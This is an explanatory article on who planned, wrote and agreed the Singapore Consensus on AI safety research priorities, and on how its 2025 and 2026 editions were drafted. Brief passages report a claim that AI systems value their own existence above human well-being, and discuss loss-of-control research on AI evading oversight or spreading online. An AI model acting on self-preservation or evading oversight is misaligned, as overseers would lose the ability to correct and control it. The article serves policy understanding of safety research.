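# Who wrote the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, and how it was agreed

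## What the Singapore Consensus is and how it came about

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a May 2025 document that sets out which technical problems in AI safety most need research. "Safe" here means trustworthy, reliable and secure. The document came out of a one-day conference that the government of Singapore convened on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society. It is not binding, so it does not require governments to spend money or companies to change their products. Singapore convened a second conference in May 2026 and issued a revised edition that July.

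The first edition divides the research into risk assessment, development and control. Staff of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singapore agency that organised the conference, summarised these areas in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD's website on AI policy. Risk assessment means measuring how severe and how likely a potential harm is, in ways that others can repeat and outside auditors can check. Development means building trustworthy systems, which involves specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system to match, and verifying that it does. Control covers the period after release, from monitoring a system and intervening when it misbehaves to preparing society for the disruption AI may bring. The three areas follow the engineering principle of defence in depth, in which each layer of protection is meant to catch what the previous one missed.

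*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers technical research and leaves out policy research. Its scope includes how to set a risk threshold (the level of danger at which someone ought to step in), but not which regulator should enforce that threshold. Casper and Mindermann (2026) describe it to policymakers as "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document". It deals mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide range of tasks. This includes the language models behind chatbots but not self-driving cars. These limits made agreement easier to reach, since people who disagree about whether and how to regulate AI can still agree that nobody yet knows how to test it properly.

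### From twelve questions to a list of priorities

The first Singapore Conference on AI, held from 4 to 6 December 2023, had a much wider subject than the 2025 conference. Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information and the Smart Nation Group in the Prime Minister's Office organised it with the Topos Institute, an American research institute. The ministry became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) in July 2024, as the Singapore Conference on AI notes in *SCAI 2023*. Forty-two delegates debated which questions about AI most needed answers and settled on 12, which MDDI listed in *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023).

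Several of the 12 questions from 2023 had little to do with safety. Delegates asked how AI could improve schooling and help solve scientific problems, and how countries might share data. Five questions dealt directly with safety or governance: how to make AI systems reliable, how to regulate them, how to elicit the values they should follow, how to evaluate their safety, and how to reduce both catastrophic risks and harms already under way. In the question about catastrophic risks, the delegates acknowledged that opinions differ on how severe, probable and urgent such risks are.

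Sixteen months later the organisers wanted something firmer. The Singapore Conference on AI's page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, says the resulting document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" about which areas of technical research matter. Agreement was therefore a stated aim of the document as well as its reported result. The organisers also call it a "living document" and invite comments from researchers elsewhere, which allowed for the 2026 revision.

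IMDA ran the 2025 event with the support of MDDI. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*, discussion on the day built on two earlier texts, the 12 questions and the International AI Safety Report. The report is a government-backed review of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Bengio also sat on the Expert Planning Committee, the eight researchers who shaped the conference programme. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was another member. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The committee also included two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook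 on AI, and Dawn Song, who specialises in computer security.

### Why Singapore convened it

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, opened the conference a week before a general election. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) began by conceding that Singapore may not design the most advanced chips or develop the most sophisticated models, but said it could still choose to prepare and to give governance as much priority as adoption. She pointed to aviation, healthcare and financial regulation, where Singapore has long held to high standards, and said AI differs from them because the science of AI safety is still at an early stage. On this argument, research has to come first, because a government cannot write good rules for a technology that nobody can yet measure well.

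Her second aim was to get research to policymakers. She told the participants that critical work often fails to reach them, and she wanted the day to produce a roadmap for safety research and a discussion of how to turn that research into "real, effective policy". The Singapore Consensus leaves out policy research, which fits a little awkwardly with this aim. In practice, the researchers dealt with the science in April, and Teo said the policy discussion would continue at a ministers' roundtable a month later.

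Minister Josephine Teo explained the national interest more fully in later speeches. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) compared AI with air travel. Neither Boeing nor Airbus is Singaporean, but the country runs a major air hub, so it has to care how others build and maintain aircraft and manage air traffic. Opening the second conference in May 2026, Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, added a commercial reason. She said Singapore cannot outspend the biggest investors in AI, so it intends to compete on trust, and she called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She also worried about depending on systems that a few companies and countries control and that a small state cannot fully inspect.

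Both speeches came after the first conference, so they are better evidence of why Singapore carried on than of why it started. They do fit what Teo argued in April 2025, and they help explain the government's interest. Singapore expects to import most of its AI, so it benefits from safety research done anywhere. The IMDA staff writing for the OECD site also gave a regional reason. Singapore chairs a working group on AI governance in Southeast Asia, and they hoped the Consensus would give the region's states a common language for cooperation. Singapore's ambitions have since grown beyond research. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules and testing standards and raised the possibility of a new international institution, as CNA reported in *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

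The date was practical because many specialists were already in Singapore that week for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which made a one-day meeting much easier to fill. ICLR is a leading machine learning conference, and this one had some 8,500 participants. Teo believed it was the first held in Asia. The government organised a Singapore AI Research Week alongside the conference, and Teo thanked many in her audience for taking part.

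### The Paris summit

News coverage contrasted the Consensus with the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Participants came from over 100 countries, according to the official statement that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published. Singapore signed the statement. In total, more than 60 governments signed, including China and the European Union, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, as Semafor reported in *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025).

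Pascale Davies covered the Consensus for Euronews when it came out, in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, and presented it as an answer to this split. The argument came from Tegmark, who told Davies that Paris "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" and that the Singapore government had been clever to reply that an agreement exists. He said the agreement included companies and rival governments as well as scientists, because safety is in everyone's interest. He noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had sent people to Singapore, and said they could share their safety concerns without giving away their "secret sauce".

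How far Tegmark was right depends on why the two governments refused to sign the declaration. Davies reports that the countries which held back objected to the declaration's emptiness, not to AI safety. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, explained the refusals differently in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. He inferred the American reason from Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit, which urged a turn away from preoccupation with safety and towards the opportunities of AI. He attributed the British refusal to alignment with Washington and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. On his account, which fits Vance's speech better, the summit exposed a real dispute between governments over how much weight safety deserves.

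Tegmark was not a neutral observer. His institute had urged countries not to sign the Paris declaration because it found the text vague and unambitious, as CSIS recounts in *France's AI Action Summit*. Still, a narrower version of his remark holds. Two governments' refusal to sign a diplomatic statement is poor evidence that researchers disagree about what to study, and a list of research priorities can correct that impression. The list cannot show that the US, British and Chinese governments agree on anything, since no government signed a commitment in it.

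There is also little sign that Paris prompted the conference. Teo mentioned the summit once in her opening remarks, as the occasion for the launch of the International AI Safety Report, and did not mention the dispute over the declaration. Only ten weeks separated the two events, and the April date was tied to that of a large machine-learning conference, so planning may well have begun before anyone refused to sign the declaration. The Paris dispute explains why reporters found the Consensus newsworthy, but there is better evidence that Singapore held the meeting for the reasons Teo gave.

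### Publication and what followed

IMDA released the document on 8 May 2025, twelve days after the conference. The promised ministers' roundtable took place behind closed doors on 28 May at ATxSummit, the main event of an annual technology gathering that IMDA organises. Teo chaired the roundtable, where technical experts presented the three research areas to ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations. According to the host's own summary, Teo (2025), *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*, the participants acknowledged the Consensus as an important document for future conversations among governments, industry and researchers. This acknowledgement was modest, since the ministers did not adopt the priorities or promise money for them, but they stressed the need for government funding of joint research between industry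 and universities.

In June the text went up on arXiv, an open archive of scientific papers, and gained a formal list of authors. The following February Singapore announced a second conference. IMDA said it was needed because AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision, were spreading rapidly and people were increasingly misusing AI for scams, cyber-attacks and sexual imagery. The resulting edition makes societal resilience, previously part of control, a fourth research area and adds a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

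Sources differ on the names and dates of the meetings. In April 2025, Teo welcomed her audience to the second Singapore Conference on AI, whereas MDDI, in *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), called the same event the inaugural International Scientific Exchange. Both are correct, because the 2025 meeting carried both names and the 2026 meeting kept only the newer one. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* mistakenly places the first exchange in May 2025, the month the Consensus was published, but the meeting took place on 26 April. It also gives 17 to 19 May for the 2026 conference, while Casper and Mindermann give 18 and 19 May.

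| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4–6 December 2023 | First Singapore Conference on AI, which produces the 12 questions |
| January 2025 | First full edition of the International AI Safety Report |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit in Paris |
| 26 April 2025 | First International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, in Singapore |
| 8 May 2025 | Publication of the Singapore Consensus |
| 28 May 2025 | Ministers' roundtable at ATxSummit |
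| 25 June 2025 | First version on arXiv, with a revised version on 30 June |
| 18–19 May 2026 | Second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Second edition of the Singapore Consensus |

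## Who planned, wrote and contributed to it

The Singapore Consensus credits people in four roles, and press accounts often fail to distinguish them. The Expert Planning Committee designed the first draft of the 2025 edition, and writing coordinators put the text together. Contributors are the conference participants named at the front of the document, who took part in the process as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. Listed authors are the people named in the paper's arXiv record. Many people hold more than one role.

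### The planning committee

The committee had eight members, all of them academics.

| Member | Affiliation in 2025 | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal; Mila, the Quebec AI institute | Canada |
| Tegan Maharaj | Mila | Canada |
| Luke Ong | Nanyang Technological University | Singapore |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | United States |
| Dawn Song | University of California, Berkeley | United States |
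| Max Tegmark | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | United States |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University | China |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | China |

None of them worked mainly for an AI company or a government, though some had ties outside the university. Tegmark had ties to the Future of Life Institute, and Zhang was a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Xue is a public policy scholar, an unusual background for a committee whose document leaves out policy research.

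The document credits the committee with designing the first draft, whereas Teo, in her opening remarks, thanked its eight members for "their intellectual rigour in shaping our programme". The Singapore Conference on AI's online directory of participants (2025) also lists Song under "Programme Committee". The two jobs overlapped a good deal. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025), the day had one session on each of the three research areas in the published text, so settling the draft's outline also settled most of the timetable.

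Short accounts of the Consensus tend to mention only half the committee. The summary in MLex's *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025) says an expert committee developed the report, but names only Bengio, Tegmark, Russell and Song. All four work in North America, though they may be the members readers are most likely to know. The summary omits both members from China and the only one from Singapore, along with Maharaj, which makes the committee look less international than it was. It also omits the people who wrote the report.

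### The writing coordinators

Tegmark, Sören Mindermann, Stephen Casper, Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee coordinated the writing in 2025. Mindermann and Casper are AI safety researchers. Casper and Tegmark were at MIT, and Wilfred and Lee work for IMDA.

Two of the five coordinators were staff of IMDA, the government agency that organised the conference, so Singapore's officials took part in the writing and did not merely publish a text by independent scientists. This does not show that IMDA decided what the document should say, and the title of coordinator does not indicate how much each person wrote.

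Tegmark is the only person who belonged to both groups. He helped design the first draft and then helped revise it into the published version using the participants' comments.

### Did Bengio lead it?

Researchers usually cite a paper with many authors by the first name on the list, so the Singapore Consensus becomes "Bengio et al." The paper's ready-made citation record also includes a tag that joins Bengio's surname to the year and title, but the record does not show that Bengio led the work.

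The author list of the Singapore Conference on AI paper has three blocks, each in alphabetical order. The eight committee members come first, from Bengio to Zhang, followed by the four coordinators who were not on the committee, from Casper to Wilfred, and then everyone else, from Vidhisha Balachandran to Djordje Žikelić. Bengio is listed first because he sat on the committee and his surname begins with B. In a single alphabetical list he would have come fifth, and the paper would have been cited as "Balachandran et al." The list also doesn't show Tegmark's second role, because his name appears only once, sixth in the committee's block.

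A few misplaced names suggest that the author list was sorted mechanically by the last word of each name, so its order can't be read as a ranking of merit or effort. Bryan Low, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, is listed under H, with his full name given as Bryan Low Kian Hsiang. Wang Jingyu, whose family name is Wang, is listed under J.

No published account names a chair of the committee. Teo thanked all eight members together and gave none of them a title. On its page about the Consensus, the Singapore Conference on AI mentions Bengio only as chair of the International AI Safety Report. That role is probably the source of much of the confusion, since the two documents cover the same subject, appeared within months of each other and both carry his name.

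Yoshua Bengio was a member of the eight-person planning committee and one of the listed authors. Those roles and his opening keynote do not amount to leading the project, though his prominence at the event could easily have given participants that impression. His keynote covered the International AI Safety Report and future research directions, and he is the only speaker the programme names. Teo named him first when she thanked the committee, in a list that was not alphabetical. Singapore Conference on AI's *Yoshua BENGIO* (2025), the organisers' profile of him, introduces him as a worldwide leader in the field.

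On formal roles alone, Tegmark was more prominent in the 2025 edition than Bengio, but those roles do not establish that he convened it. IMDA was the organiser, and Davies describes Tegmark only as a contributor. Members of a planning committee commonly suggest names and encourage colleagues to come, and Tegmark may well have done both. He also remained close to the project. Opening the second conference in May 2026, Teo said that she had met him that morning and that they had talked about how timely the previous year's work had proved. Her remark shows that the minister valued his involvement, but not that the first meeting was his idea.

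### How the organisers gathered the contributors

The contributors were the people who came to the conference. The organisers had planned to bring together 50 of "the best global minds" from academia, industry and government, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety*, published before the event. More than 100 people took part.

The organisers have published no selection criteria for either conference. The announcement does not say who would pick the 50, whether people could apply, or how the organisers meant to balance countries and disciplines. IMDA had a registration link on its page for the 2026 conference, but described those attending only as "the top global AI experts" and did not explain who could register.

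The contributors are not a representative sample of AI researchers, and nobody has claimed that they are. The 2025 meeting fell in the same week as ICLR, so it was probably easiest for machine-learning researchers to attend and harder for specialists in fields such as law or public health. People who think AI safety research is a poor use of money also had little reason to spend a day drawing up its priorities. This does not mean the organisers chose badly, since a hundred well-informed people can produce a good list of research problems.

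According to the day's programme, the three main sessions took four hours, breakout groups took another hour at lunchtime, and takeaways and closing remarks took a final hour. With more than 100 people taking part, each had little time to speak, so anyone who wanted to change the text in detail must have relied largely on written comments.

After the 2025 text was published, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub held a workshop in Singapore, with IMDA's support, to collect views on what was working in it and what was missing. In their invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, they promised to gather "diverse voices", though the hosts had to approve each registration. The invitation page showed 38 people as going. Attendees could comment on the Consensus, but attending did not in itself make anyone a contributor to either edition.

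### Where the contributors came from

*Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA staff, gives Singapore's own figure of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. Other accounts use the same figure but describe the people differently. Davies wrote that "leaders from 11 countries" attended, including the US, China and the EU. The EU is not a country, and "leaders" could suggest ministers or heads of government agencies. The IMDA article's wording is safer, because an expert who works in the United States does not represent the American government.

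The same caution applies to reports that the US took part. Several Americans did, including three members of the planning committee. But Davies does not name any US government institute among those attending, and a participant's nationality or workplace does not show that the US government took part.

MDDI described the 2025 participants as "representing industry, civil society and government". This description leaves out universities, which employed most of the planning committee and many of the other participants. The word "representing" is also hard to reconcile with the document's statement that contributors took part as individuals.

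Together, the organisers' directory and the author list name many researchers from Singapore, including Low and his colleague Anthony Tung at the National University of Singapore, Žikelić at Singapore Management University, and Cheston Tan and Joey Zhou at A*STAR, the government's science and technology research agency. They also name Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and Benjamin Prud'homme, who runs policy and global affairs at Mila, both from Canada, and Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford. Those from industry worked at companies ranging from Google DeepMind to WIZ.AI, a much smaller firm whose co-founder and chairman, HongJiang Zhang, is a listed author.

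The civil-society contingent included people from several organisations dedicated to AI safety. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety are all listed authors. They brought considerable technical knowledge, but they already agreed that the subject deserves more research.

### Participants, contributors and authors

The 2025 edition names 113 contributors, counting the committee and the coordinators. The arXiv record lists 86 people: eight committee members, four other coordinators and 74 further contributors. It has 88 entries, which people often give as the number of authors, but two people appear twice. Wilfred is listed among the coordinators and again in the long final block, and Lee's second entry has her name in a different order, as "Wan Lee Sie".

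All 86 listed authors are among the 113 contributors, so the other 27, roughly a quarter, are not listed authors. One of them is a software engineer at Google DeepMind in the United States, whom the organisers label "Contributor" in Singapore Conference on AI's *Jong LEE* (2025). Zhou of A*STAR, who is in the directory as a participant, is not a listed author either.

Neither the organisers nor the authors have explained the omissions, and it would be wrong to treat the missing names as a record of dissent. The arXiv record lists only 86 people as authors. The full count of 113 covers everyone who took part in the process, whereas authorship of a scientific paper normally implies some responsibility for its contents.

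Attendance at the conference is weaker evidence of involvement than being listed as an author or contributor. Davies reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had people there. Johannes Heidecke and Adam Kalai, who both worked at OpenAI, are listed as authors. Jong Lee of Google DeepMind was a contributor but not an author, so each person's role needs to be checked separately. The presence of some employees does not show that the companies themselves wrote the Singapore Consensus.

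### What changed in 2026

For the second edition a Steering Committee of 14 replaced the planning committee. All eight original members stayed, and six people joined them:

- **Andrew Yao**, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University who won the Turing Award in 2000
- **Bowen Zhou**, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute with government backing
- **Brian Tse**, the founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance
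- **Chris Meserole** of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up
- **Mohan Kankanhalli**, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore
- **Wan Sie Lee** of IMDA, a writing coordinator in 2025

Tse, Kankanhalli and Lee were already listed authors of the first edition. The other three were not.

In 2025 the committee consisted entirely of academics. The additions included a government official, the head of a national-level laboratory, someone from an industry body and the founder of a safety organisation. The committee's work also changed, since the 2026 edition describes it as receiving the draft for comment together with the participants. By main employer, China overtook the United States as the largest group, going from two members to five while the United States went from three to four. Singapore went from one to three,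 and Canada kept its two.

The committee had grown from eight members to 14, but they still came from the same four countries. None of them worked mainly in Europe, Japan, South Korea, India, Africa or Latin America. In her 2026 speech, Teo asked the AI community to broaden participation, arguing that few countries shape advanced AI while many will live with its effects. The conference drew more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, up from 11 countries the year before, and the United Nations Development Programme attended.

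The writing team grew from five coordinators in 2025 to seven. Three of them were lead writers: Casper and Mindermann, who had both coordinated the first edition, and Galeev, who is not among its listed authors. The title of lead writer is new and lets readers see who had the main responsibility for the text, which the 2025 credits did not show.

The 2026 edition also credits a secretariat, with staff from IMDA, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. Lee, Tse and Tegmark, respectively, represent these organisations on the Steering Committee. The overlap is not improper and probably made the work easier to organise, but it gave the three bodies more influence over the second edition than an ordinary contributor had.

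## How the text was drafted and in what sense it is a consensus

For the 2025 edition, the planners compiled a draft from proposals that researchers had already published, then asked the participants to comment on it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in one paragraph, which gives the order of the steps but few dates.

### From published agendas to a finished text

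The main source was the International AI Safety Report. Song and colleagues name 13 other agendas and surveys. Three came from companies: Anthropic's recommended research directions, Google DeepMind's plan for making very advanced AI safe, and OpenAI's account of how it thinks about safety. Two came from government bodies: the UK AI Security Institute's list of research it wanted to fund, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models. Most of the rest are research papers, including a survey of open problems in technical AI governance and a 2021 paper on the ethical and social risks of language models.

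Some of the people who worked on the Consensus had already co-written one of these agendas. Bengio, Song and Mindermann co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Casper co-wrote the governance survey, and two contributors, Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, co-wrote a list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. So the draft contained some of the participants' published views before anyone met, which made agreement more likely.

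The Expert Planning Committee designed what the text calls a consultation draft, and the organisers sent it to all participants, who discussed it on 26 April. Song and colleagues mention "several rounds of updates" in response to written and in-person comments, but don't say how many came before the meeting and how many after. The reference list includes an Anthropic research post dated 24 April, so the coordinators were still adding material two days before the conference or later. The twelve days between the meeting and publication were enough to collect comments and fix obvious problems, but were a short time for a hundred people to debate a text with 148 references.

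### What the word "consensus" claims

Song and colleagues say they designed the document to "synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". This does not mean that every participant agreed with every sentence, and Song and colleagues report no vote, no threshold for what counts as broad, and no record of who objected to what. The document recommends a more formal method, the Delphi method, for assessing AI risks. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, and the organisers report how far the answers converged. Nothing in the published account suggests that the planners used this method on their own draft.

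Accounts from Singapore describe the agreement in stronger terms. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA staff, says the Consensus "reflects shared priorities of over 100 AI experts". A notice on the Singapore AI Safety Institute's website, dated the day of publication, credits the participants with collectively identifying and demonstrating consensus. Both descriptions may be roughly true, but the drafting process did not measure how many of the experts shared each priority.

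The implicit argument for calling the text a consensus is that the participants were diverse and could all comment, so whatever remained in the text is broadly agreed.

The participants were diverse in nationality and employer. The contributors include people from Microsoft, Meta, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long worried about human extinction, and ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The participants' views of the subject were probably less diverse, since sceptics had little reason to attend. Several large American AI companies had employees on the 2025 list, but no large Chinese AI company did.

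Every participant received the draft and so could, in principle, comment on it. How many did is unknown, as is which comments the coordinators accepted. A participant who sent no comments may have agreed with the text or may not have had time to respond.

Song and colleagues write that they tried to include the terms and topics that researchers suggested. That is a reasonable way to treat a hundred colleagues, but it favours adding things. A topic could enter the Singapore Consensus because a few people wanted it and nobody minded, even if most didn't consider it a priority.

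The treatment of AI systems' "values" shows the effect. In the section on specifying what a system should do, Song and colleagues state that widely used AI systems value their own existence more than human well-being, citing work that Hendrycks co-wrote. In the section on testing, they warn that measurements of a system's values can change greatly with simple features of the experiment, citing a paper that Casper co-wrote. The second finding is a reason to doubt the first, and a reader cannot tell which the contributors broadly accept. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues dropped the first claim from the corresponding passage.

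The contributors appear to have broadly accepted these topics as worth researching. The process does not show that they agreed on which topics matter most, even though the title refers to priorities.

### The limits that the authors concede

Outside criticism of the drafting is hard to find, and the frankest account of its weaknesses is in the 2026 edition's conclusion. Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement among contributors, but say that not all of them agree on how to rank the research objectives. They also note that the contributors wrote in English and came from only some parts of the world, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. They mention "some points of disagreement" without listing them, though a funder would learn a lot from such a list.

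The first edition addresses some likely objections by keeping its scope narrow, leaving out policy, and by including a glossary. Song and colleagues define terms only for use in the document and make "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions are better than others. This let people work on a common text without first settling what "intelligence" or "alignment" means. The drawback is that two people can both support alignment research and have different projects in mind, since the authors acknowledge that researchers use "alignment" in incompatible ways.

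The organisers also answer that the text is a living document. That is a fair reply to complaints about omissions, because Singapore revised the text in 2026. It is less helpful for judging how firm the agreement was in May 2025.

### Whether companies or governments endorsed it

Two OpenAI employees contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and one of its 13 source agendas is OpenAI's. But Song and colleagues state that contributors give their views "in their individual capacities" and do not necessarily speak for their organisations, so it would be wrong to say that OpenAI endorsed the document. Tegmark told Davies that the companies had sent people to Singapore, but a company can send an employee to a conference without its management approving, or even reading, the resulting document.

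The disclaimer also covers public officials. The 2025 contributors include staff of the European Union's AI Office and of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. Their participation shows that these bodies took an interest, but it does not commit the EU, Britain, Japan or South Korea to anything. The only contributor from any American government body worked for New York City's technology office, so the list is especially poor evidence of the US federal government's position.

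Singapore's government is the exception and can fairly be said to back the Consensus. It convened the meeting, its officials helped coordinate the writing, and one of its agencies published the text and promotes it abroad.

### Agreeing to study a risk without agreeing that it is likely

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The 2025 edition includes research on assessing this risk. Following the International AI Safety Report, Song and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. They treat the disagreement as a reason for the research, since better methods would produce evidence and might bring opinions closer together.

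This position is coherent because people who find loss of control implausible and people who expect it within a few years can both want a reliable test of whether an AI system can evade oversight. Each group expects the results to support its view.

The agreement would be harder to maintain if somebody had to set a budget. A person who puts the chance near zero has good reason to spend the money on countering fraud or deepfakes instead. The 2025 text does not allocate money or rank this research against other topics, so no contributor had to make that choice.

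The 2026 edition omits the passage about expert disagreement from its loss-of-control section. Bengio and colleagues write there that assessing the risk is still more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. They describe "credible fears" that some AI systems may soon spread online like an invasive species, but say that the AI systems of the time could not yet cause a full loss of control. They give no evidence in that section that experts had agreed on the odds, so the deletion does not show that the dispute had ended.

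### The planners' own research

Three of the research directions in the 2025 text draw on work by members of the committee that designed its first draft:

- **Scientist AI** is Bengio's proposal for a system with no goals of its own that would estimate how likely another AI's planned action is to break safety rules, and block the risky ones.
- **Guaranteed safe AI** is a programme, set out in a paper by David Dalrymple with Bengio, Russell and Tegmark among the co-authors, for building systems that come with a mathematical proof or a calculated probability that they will behave as specified.
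- **The MIT paper**, by Joshua Engels, Tegmark and two colleagues, tries to measure how reliably weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones.

The overlap extends beyond the committee. Dalrymple, Engels and Subhash Kantamneni, another of Engels's co-authors, were all contributors. Contributors' work also appears in many other parts of the text.

Some of this is unavoidable, because the organisers wanted leading researchers, who have their own research programmes, and a list that left out everything its planners had worked on would have odd gaps. But a reader may take a topic's inclusion as a sign of independent approval when its own proponents helped to draft the list. Song and colleagues cite the papers properly but do not point out the connection. The connection matters more now that inclusion may bring funding. Teo told the 2026 conference that she was encouraged by offers of funding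 for research projects "prioritised through the Consensus", though she did not name the funders or the sums.

However, Song and colleagues also say plainly that current methods cannot give strong guarantees about how the most advanced systems will behave, which is the main objection to the guaranteed-safety programme.

The 2026 edition is even less enthusiastic. It moves guaranteed safety from its own subsection into a shorter one on verification, where Bengio and colleagues call the methods neither common nor practical for the most advanced systems. The kind of work in the MIT paper was a "promising" approach to oversight in 2025, but the 2026 edition drops the word "promising". It also adds a warning that research on supervising very capable AI could help developers build systems that humans cannot reliably monitor. The description of Scientist AI is almost unchanged. These edits suggest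 that an idea could be revised even if one of its authors was on the committee, though nobody has published who asked for the changes.

### Areas of mutual interest

Companies and countries that compete over AI may still gain by sharing research on some safety topics. The Consensus calls these topics "areas of mutual interest" and compares them with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share safety information because a crash damages confidence in flying generally. The 2025 examples include thresholds for dangerous levels of risk, records of serious incidents, and lessons about which risk-management practices work.

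The idea comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same month as the conference. Bengio and Mindermann are among its co-authors, so this idea too came partly from people who worked on the Consensus. One of the paper's historical examples is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides were safer if neither had an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

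AI safety research is often harder to separate from sensitive work. Bucknall and colleagues describe several ways in which cooperation can backfire:

- It can make AI more capable in general, including in dangerous ways.
- It can help a rival catch up.
- It can expose secrets.
- It can give a hostile partner the chance to plant a hidden flaw in shared infrastructure.

They compared four areas of research against such risks and found that two may be especially suitable for cooperation: ways of verifying what others are doing with AI, and shared protocols. Cooperation on testing models for knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons is more delicate, because the tests themselves can involve national-security information. The Consensus includes a similar caution about sharing methods that draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

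Bucknall and colleagues studied the risks of cooperation and explicitly left its specific benefits to later work. The 2025 edition nevertheless cites them for a definition based on benefit: research and information that developers would find it "in their self-interest to share widely". The 2026 edition has a better match, defining the areas as those where collaboration carries "minimal downside risks". It also has more examples, such as filters that keep child sexual abuse material and bioweapon instructions out of training data. (Its citations misdate the paper to 2005.)

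Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately, from collaboration, in which they work towards those goals together. The Consensus is coordination between individual researchers, who agreed on a list of research topics. It matters that the parties are researchers because, according to Bucknall and colleagues' review of relations between the United States and China, academics in the two countries work together a great deal, while their governments cooperate on AI much less.

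Incident reporting may show whether governments will go further. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for it at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Both editions of the Consensus treat shared incident reporting as an area of mutual interest, though Wong may not have taken the idea from them.

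### The 2026 revision

The revision followed much the same steps, with more time and a different role for the committee.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | International AI Safety Report and 13 named agendas | 2025 edition, International AI Safety Report and other agendas, without a list |
| First draft | The planning committee designed it | The account of the process names no designer |
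| Who received the draft | All participants | The Steering Committee and all participants |
| Conference | One day, 11 countries | Two days, 13 countries |
| Time from conference to publication | 12 days | At least six weeks |
| Research areas | Three | Four |

Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub held a workshop on the first edition, where they asked participants which priorities were still urgent and what the next version should emphasise. They welcomed ethicists and policy specialists as well as technical researchers, and nobody needed to have read the Consensus beforehand. Bengio and colleagues do not mention the workshop in their account of the process, so its influence on the new text is uncertain. Concordia AI's influence is clearer, because it supplied one of the three lead writers.

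Because the Steering Committee now received the draft at the same time as the participants, the lead writers had more responsibility for the initial text, and the committee looks more like senior reviewers. The contributors also now included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, which partly filled the gap in Chinese industry representation. The sentence describing the result as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus" was unchanged, and again there is no published vote or record of objections.

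The largest structural change was to make societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm that AI causes, a fourth research area. The 2025 version covered it in a single paragraph at the end of the section on control. Bengio and colleagues expanded it because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The new section covers monitoring of how AI spreads and is used, which was previously in the control section, and adds work on responding to incidents and on rules and infrastructure for AI agents.

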